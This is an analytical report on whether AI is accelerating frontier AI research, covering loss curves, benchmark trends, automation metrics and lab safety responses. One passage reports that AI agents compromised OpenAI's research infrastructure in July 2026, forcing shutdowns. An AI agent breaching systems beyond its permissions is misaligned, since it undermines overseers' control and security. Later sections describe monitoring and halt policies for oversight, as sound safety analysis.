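Pretraining loss shows a sharper acceleration than benchmarks do, but it covers only the first stage of training. By one analysis, OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast in 2026 as it had since 2022. The loss had barely moved in 2024 and 2025, while benchmark progress was speeding up, so the acceleration appears in different years on the two measures.

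### How the measure works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. Suppose an older model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, and a newer one gave them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5:

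older model: (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92

newer model: (0.51 + 1.20 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.80

This average is the log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. A log-perplexity of 0.92 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.92), or about 40%.

Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it. If they use the same text for years, they don't have to link old and new benchmarks on a common scale. Loss also reflects improvements that pass-or-fail scoring would miss. A model that raises its probability for the right token from 40% to 50% gets a lower loss, even if that token was already its top prediction.

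Benchmarks stop being useful much sooner than pretraining loss does. Epoch AI found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, in the post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI could transform pretraining research. The loss is measured on OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose this measure because it is the one the company relies on most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their loss on code is a poor guide to what they could do.

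The table gives some of the values. The values with three decimal places come from a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
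| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.76 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.73 |

The typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI associates this seemingly modest gain with very large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

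### Seven times faster than what?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR with their colleague Tom Cunningham. They fitted a line with one bend, as Epoch AI had done for the capability index, and put the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unreleased model, which would probably have made the second part of the line steeper still.

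Because the earlier slope is close to zero, a small change in it changes this ratio enormously. The table uses a later slope of 0.156 throughout and earlier slopes calculated from pairs of published values.

| Baseline period | Fall in loss | Years | Fall per year | 2026 rate divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to o3 | 0.088 | 2.4 | 0.037 | 4 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.008 | 2.1 | 0.004 | 41 |
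| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.114 | 2.25 | 0.051 | 3 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 2.0 | 0.017 | 9 |

Starting four months later, at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, raises the ratio from 4 to 41. The 41 is itself uncertain because OpenAI reported GPT-4's loss to only two decimals, and with rounding alone the ratio could be anywhere from 25 to more than 100. Dating GPT-3.5 to its first version in March 2022, instead of the launch of ChatGPT that November, would raise the 4 to 5.5.

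METR's fitted line uses all the models and is steadier than any of these pairs, but the ratio still has the same near-zero slope in its denominator. The yearly falls are easier to interpret than the ratio. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would need about nine months to repeat the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5.

### Why one would expect a slowdown

Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it, predict that the fall in loss should slow down over time. A common form is

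loss = floor + k / compute^α

where k and α are constants that researchers fit to training runs. The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name. More compute removes only the loss above the floor, and each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of what is left.

Under a scaling law, steady exponential growth in effective compute makes the loss curve flatten. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 20% of the loss above it. A developer who starts at 0.90 and multiplies effective compute by ten every year reaches 0.82, then 0.756, then 0.705, so the yearly falls shrink from 0.08 to 0.064 to 0.051. OpenAI's line got steeper, and even a straight line would mean that effective compute was growing faster than exponentially.

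This makes loss a conservative measure of acceleration, but how conservative depends on the floor, which nobody knows. The next table shows the increase in effective compute a developer would need to reduce loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with different floors. It keeps the invented 20%, which researchers would in practice estimate together with the floor.

| Floor | Loss above the floor at the start | Loss above the floor at the end | Increase in effective compute |
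|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 85 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 250,000 times |

The last row is hard to believe, which suggests that the floor is well below 0.7 or that the 20% is wrong. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of its measure. It warns that progress will seem to slow as models approach the floor, even as each small drop in loss corresponds to a larger increase in intelligence. If loss declines more slowly in the future, that will therefore be poor evidence that AI progress has slowed.

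### Two years of research at once?

If OpenAI is right that long-term research and compute contributed more to the steep fall in 2026 than automation did, the record shows a large acceleration caused mainly by humans. By contrast, METR judged that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra progress at Anthropic by October. The companies may really differ, but METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI gave its explanation in a footnote and no outsider has examined it.

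A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the human explanation should be the default and criticizes METR's post for omitting it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed about five or six months later, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated ideas and scale up in several quick steps with chips it already had.

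The pause is well documented. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10^27 calculations, and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You and others expected the scale-up to resume once the companies had more chips.

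The published values fit quite well with gw's account that OpenAI stalled and then caught up. Loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year over the 3.7 years from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, almost the same as the 0.037 a year from GPT-3.5 to o3. But scaling laws would have predicted a slower fall by now, so effective compute may have accelerated somewhat even after allowing for the catch-up.

If the backlog explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare chips. A feedback loop would instead keep the fall at 0.156 a year or speed it up. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would go from 0.73 to 0.70 in about ten weeks and to 0.68 in about seventeen. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, but it wouldn't show whether the ideas behind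 those methods came from people or AI.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss does not capture gains from post-training, and the model cannot reason before each prediction when loss is measured. OpenAI acknowledges that written-out reasoning greatly raises a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

Kaplan's comparison shows how much pretraining loss leaves out. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss and o3's was only 0.002 lower, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index (AECI) were 127, 142.5 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models used to gain 13.6 points a year, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Scores also rose with little change in loss across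 Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

An evaluator who tracked only pretraining loss would therefore have missed the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI points to three changes in those months that loss would not reflect: reasoning, reinforcement learning, and the use of more compute when running models.

OpenAI responds that later training only draws out what pretraining created. GPT-4's base model could already benefit from written-out reasoning in March 2023, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models and release the first one 18 months later. Loss might therefore give early warning of abilities that benchmarks will show only after developers learn to use them. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that forecast is a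 poor guide to the finished model when post-training is improving as fast as it did in 2024.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. OpenAI has little held-out data, and a loss curve can mislead in several ways.

One problem is that loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model gets better at predicting code if its developer adds more code to the training data, even if the model improves at nothing else. Patel and Han (2026) avoided using loss for this reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.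 If that also holds at frontier companies, most pretraining progress comes from changes to the training data, which make losses on a fixed text hard to compare.

The loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the negative logarithms for a whole text add up to 900, a tokenizer that splits the text into 1,000 tokens gives a loss of 0.90, and one that splits it into 950 gives 0.95, even though the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 in the old units. The loss would then have fallen more during the flat years than the chart shows, and the ratio of 7.1 would be too high.

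A common way to compare models with different tokenizers is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this for comparisons between companies. Microsoft did not need it to compare its own MAI-2 model with OpenAI's models, because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text. MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most companies will not give private code to a competitor, so a shared measure would need a new held-out text.

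An artefact probably does not explain the whole bend. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses together and largely cancels out in comparisons between models. A tokenizer change in 2024 can't have caused a fall in 2026. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics also began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and better prediction of OpenAI's code would not have been enough to produce them. The change in the training data is harder to rule out and could have exaggerated the fall.

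### When loss and benchmarks disagree

The two measures have different blind spots, so a disagreement between them can help locate the source of a speed-up.

| Pretraining loss | Benchmark scores | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls faster | Rise faster | Base models are improving faster, and developers can already use the gains |
| No change | Rise faster | Post-training or reasoning has improved, or developers are tuning models to the benchmarks |
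| Falls faster | No change | The benchmarks are saturated, developers have not yet drawn out the new abilities, or the gain is specific to the test text |

The second row describes 2024 and 2025. The first half of 2026 was closer to the third row, because the industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 15 points a year until June. As a rough comparison, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither was a reasoning model. If every fall of 0.028 were worth 10 points, a fall of 0.156 a year would raise the score by 56 points a year, compared with the actual rise of about 15.

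That exchange rate is certainly too generous, because GPT-4.5 also came out nine months later and had newer post-training. Timing also explains some of the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still at about GPT-4.5's loss, so much of the fall came with later models. Even so, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss does not imply a sevenfold change in the growth of general capability. METR's estimate for Anthropic, based mainly on benchmarks, was about twofold.

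Anthropic's data come closer to the first row. On 4 December, Kaplan published the company's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model to three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on the capability index. Saturated tests or a changed tokenizer could distort one of these measures, but neither would easily produce a jump in both.

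A jump in both is still not evidence that AI caused it, because a larger training run would have the same effect. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations to train. That is under a tenth of You's estimate for the next step in the old GPT trend, so better methods and data must have mattered a great deal for those models. McCandlish gave no figure for the November model.

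## What can a capability trend miss, and which other signs help?

The capability trend can stay steady even when AI is contributing a lot to progress, if other sources of progress are slowing down at the same time. The trend also lags months behind the research it reflects. Developers have begun to publish measures of what AI does inside their research teams. These measures give earlier notice, but nobody has established how closely any of them tracks the speed of progress.

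### Can a steady trend rule out help from AI?

Anthropic adopted the capability trend because it reasoned that if overall progress had not sped up, one could be "reasonably sure" that AI had not sped it up. That inference holds only if everything else that drives progress continues at the same pace.

Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, 7.5 from growth in compute and 7.5 from better algorithms. Then chip deliveries slow, and compute contributes only 3 points a year. Over the same period, AI doubles the contribution from algorithms to 15 points a year.

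| | From compute | From algorithms | Total points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| After, with AI | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| After, if there had been no AI | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The slope ratio is 18/15, or 1.2, which is well below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used and small enough to be mistaken for noise. But without AI, progress would have dropped to 10.5 points a year, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (18/10.5). If chip deliveries then recovered, progress would jump to 22.5 points a year, and evaluators would first notice an acceleration even though AI's contribution had not changed.

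One more estimate would repair the argument:

progress multiplier = slope ratio / (rate without AI / old rate)

In the example this is 1.2/0.7. An evaluator who finds a slope ratio of 1.2 and wants to rule out a multiplier of 2 has to show that progress without AI would still be running at more than 60% of its old rate. If noisy scores mean the ratio could be as high as 1.5, that figure rises to 75%. Records of compute and staffing help show how fast progress would be without AI. METR saw such records at Anthropic, but outsiders normally can't.

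OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an interruption of this kind. In July, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In August, new security restrictions cut the chips allocated to its Astra-class models by a further 59% in a week, although researchers moved most of that capacity to other models. Any slowdown from these measures would offset help from AI, and the capability trend alone would not reveal this offset.

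Faster growth in other inputs causes the opposite error. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They left open how much of the gain came from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but spending also pays for staff and experiments.

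### Lag and release dates

A model's score reflects help from earlier models, so the trend lags behind what AI is doing for research now, which can change a lot in the meantime. At OpenAI, for example, the time agents worked per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October 2026, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

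OpenAI's capability trend was only slightly steeper than the industry's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The small difference is weak evidence that OpenAI's AI agents achieved little, because most of the growth in their use came too late to affect the models measured.

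Release dates can also distort the apparent pace of progress. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, for a steady gain of 15 points a year. If it holds one model back for two months but releases the others immediately, its public record shows a gain of 5 points in six months and then another 5 in two. The rate appears to triple from 10 to 30 points a year.

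The short gap between releases probably exaggerated the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's steepest fit, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The score rose by about 8 points, which used to take six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model. A company that develops two classes side by side can release them close together even if its research is moving at a steady pace.

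Measuring the rate over a full year removes most of this distortion but makes detection slower. Dating models from when staff could first use them, as METR did with Anthropic's unreleased models, removes the effect of deliberately delayed releases.

### Paying more for each answer

A company can also raise a model's score by letting it use more inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs. The model might write out more reasoning or make several attempts. Anthropic's index takes each model's best result across settings, so a new setting that uses much more compute could lift the trend even if the underlying model had barely improved.

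Such a gain is real, but it ends when the cost per task gets too high. It also contributes less to a feedback loop than a better model would, because it makes AI labour more expensive.

A comment under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how quickly inference costs and time horizons double. If both double every four months, AI still costs the same fraction of a person's wages, because a task that is twice as long also takes twice as much human labour. If the horizon doubles every four months but the cost doubles every three, the horizon grows 8-fold in a year and the cost 16-fold, so AI becomes twice as expensive relative to a person. The post itself concludes that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable growth in inference spending.

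### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Even an accurate benchmark trend may not match what AI can do for researchers. Naam's November 2026 critique of such trends uses OpenAI and Google data on how often AI agents completed tasks inside the two companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from capability scores gave roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

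Naam's claim that the gap is growing rests on OpenAI's figure, which rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. For the September edition, an AI classifier estimated the length of each task and judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

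These figures support Naam's claim that AI is much less capable at real work better than his claim that the gap is growing. One can draw a curve of the kind METR uses through the two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. It gives these rough time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
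| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At METR's recent trend of doubling every four months, growth over the same seven months would be 3.4 times. Growth on real work was therefore only a little below the benchmark trend at a 50% success rate, but far below it at 80%. The 80% figures are less reliable because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

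The pattern would make sense if agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool. If they failed 15% of tasks that way, they could become far better at long tasks while their 80% horizon stayed short. Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure for such failures, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated to agents, which could also have affected the trend. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers delegated harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suited agents.

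Part of the gap comes from how people define the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave gaps of three to four times, which messier work could easily explain. A gap of constant size would not affect the growth rate anyway.

Other evidence suggests that high scores overstate how useful models are at work. A November report by Kelly Hong, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the capability index. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to question extrapolations from the index and the time horizon. But if the 50% horizon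 in real work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, the trends are still useful for judging the pace of progress.

Past forecasts give some reason not to discount the trends too heavily. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published a month before Naam's essay, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Professional-level forecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This does not directly answer Naam, because AI can beat most forecasts and still do worse at work than on benchmarks.

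### How much of the research does AI do?

Companies can also measure AI's part in research directly. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the work AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the resulting index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

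Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate Claude's role in its research and development. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A comment on Redwood Research's blog raises the more basic objection that AI also changes what work a company does. Suppose AI leads 10 of a company's 100 tasks, and staff then give it 25 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share rises from 10% to 28% (35 of 125 tasks), but the original work is no faster.

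The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that companies can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and that automating a process may not speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they deliver products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would limit the pace of progress. He also worries that researchers who rely on similar models will end up with similar ideas.

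Code output is easier to count but even harder to interpret. Anthropic's October securities filing reported that daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, up from 8 times in the second. That is a more than fivefold rise in one quarter, whereas METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up about twofold in a year.

Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity over quality. Redwood Research argues that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may become less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce.

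Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save the company four years of research time.

OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August. But the company's compute had grown significantly too, so we can't tell from this count how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the extra compute.

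### Can AI make research decisions?

People still choose most research directions, so better judgement in AI would be an early sign that it could soon do more than assist. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026, each just before a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI or the researcher chose better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

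Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. The improvement between models is more informative. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so a rise of 13 points is only just distinguishable from chance. The judge might also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

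A simpler approach is to ask researchers who had the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights, while another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts separate AI's ideas from the effect of more chips. However, researchers can give them only after the work is done, and the accounts leave out the time AI saves in testing people's ideas.

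### What would the same progress cost?

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to less than two. To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then worked alone to improve on a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

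The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. All the human effort in the contest would have cost about $250,000, so even the highest horizon was little more than 1% of that. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle, but that most only adjusted settings.

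The expenditure horizon counts wages, experiments and the cost of running the AI in the same currency, so a developer can't make a model look better just by spending more on inference. But the estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and METR did not test the newest models. METR also tested AI only on its own, whereas most researchers use it as a tool. To measure how much AI helps researchers, METR would need to compare the same people working with and without it.

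OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents can do as much with 60% of its staff, the agents are worth a 1.67-fold increase in staff. That is well below the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff reported in April. In Greenblatt's formula, 30% less compute reduces research output by about 15%, so the compute answer implies that the agents raise output by only about 17%. These figures are still opinions, but people may exaggerate less when they have to name something they would give up.

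Outsiders can watch the price of computing power. Todd argues that if AI workers become more valuable, the price of the chips they run on should rise. In April he reported that prices, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices.

The table compares these signs by when a speed-up would appear in them and by how well they separate AI's contribution from that of compute and staff.

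| Sign | Latest figure | Leads or lags | Separates AI from compute and staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trend | About twice the old rate at Anthropic (October 2026) | Lags by months | No |
| Success on real research tasks | 46% on tasks of two to four hours (October) | Leads | Partly: it measures AI's ability but not the effect on progress |
| Share of work led by AI | 26% (August) | Leads | Partly: it measures AI's role but not the value of the work |
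| Code per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level (third quarter) | Leads | Poorly: it allows for staff numbers but not for the value of the code |
| Choice of next research step | AI preferred in 64% of cases (April) | Leads | Yes, but only for judgement |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to $3,300 | Leads | Yes, but only for AI working alone |
| Credit for main ideas | Mostly people, some shared with AI (November) | Lags | Yes, but it leaves out time saved |
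| What staff would give up | 40% of staff or 30% of compute | Roughly current | Yes, in the staff's opinion |
| Price of computing power | Up 30% in four months (April) | Uncertain | No |

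## What should developers do when the trend shows acceleration?

When the trend accelerates, developers should immediately take the steps that would be worthwhile even if the alarm is false, such as tightening security and recording what their AI agents do. They would give up far more by delaying or halting development, so they should have stronger evidence before doing that. But that evidence takes months to collect, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI have both proposed limits that would apply whether or not anyone has detected an acceleration.

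### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the strictest response. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But this threshold is also the hardest to reach. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 and may remove the halt requirement.

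Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. It also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company releases the model or uses it on a large scale internally.

Anthropic's policy is to respond mainly with closer monitoring. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a planned "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and find more jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all its outside bug hunters combined. Its risk reports are to describe progress on these plans, subject to external review. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry,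 but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Eight of twelve published safety policies included conditions for halting development, according to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues.

### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

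A forecast gives developers earlier warning than scores do, but outsiders can't check it. According to Zinner, the filing did not include the names of the future models, a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expected from them. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. Zinner found no announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

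Anthropic described its main precautions on 30 November. It had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited internal use of another, and will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied by January.

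Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its filing of 26 October, before METR published its finding. The delay was therefore not a response to the publication, though Anthropic may have known roughly what METR would report, because METR had been working inside the company since August. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the precautions did not stop it from launching new products.

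### How much progress happens before a response?

In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the breakpoint test took two to three months to detect a doubling of speed, and about as long to detect larger increases. The company then needs time to investigate and respond:

progress before the response = speed × (detection time + response time)

The table gives the result in months of progress at the normal rate. The three months for a response are an assumption.

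| Time since the speed-up began | At 2 times the normal rate | At 5 times the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (fast detection) | 4 months | 10 months |
| 3 months (slower detection) | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months (slower detection, then 3 months to respond) | 12 months | 30 months |

On Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year, 15 months of progress is 17 points, slightly more than the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. If progress sped up to five times the normal rate, models would gain those 17 points before anyone detected the change.

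Anthropic responded more slowly than the simulations would suggest. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025. Anthropic reported a bend in its trend about six months later, in April 2026, and said in November that it had met its threshold. METR estimates that progress was 1.9 times as fast as normal. At that rate, the company made about eleven months' worth of normal progress before it reported the bend, and about two years' worth before it declared the threshold met. Some of the delay in declaring the threshold met was justified, because people probably caused much of the early acceleration. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after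 it had happened.

Better statistics would shorten only the detection time. Developers can shorten the response time by preparing while progress is still normal. They can write the stricter security rules, build the monitoring tools and agree on who may stop a training run. At five times the normal rate of progress, responding a month sooner avoids five months' worth of normal progress without the new safeguards.

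### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a company delays training by six weeks whenever the test raises an alarm. With a 10% chance of a real doubling and the average error rates used earlier, the test raises 3.8 false alarms for every correct one. The company therefore delays training unnecessarily by about 23 weeks for every real acceleration the test catches. A stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would reduce this to about five weeks if it caught half of the real accelerations.

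Six weeks is a substantial delay for a frontier developer. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Staff could also learn to ignore the test after repeated false alarms.

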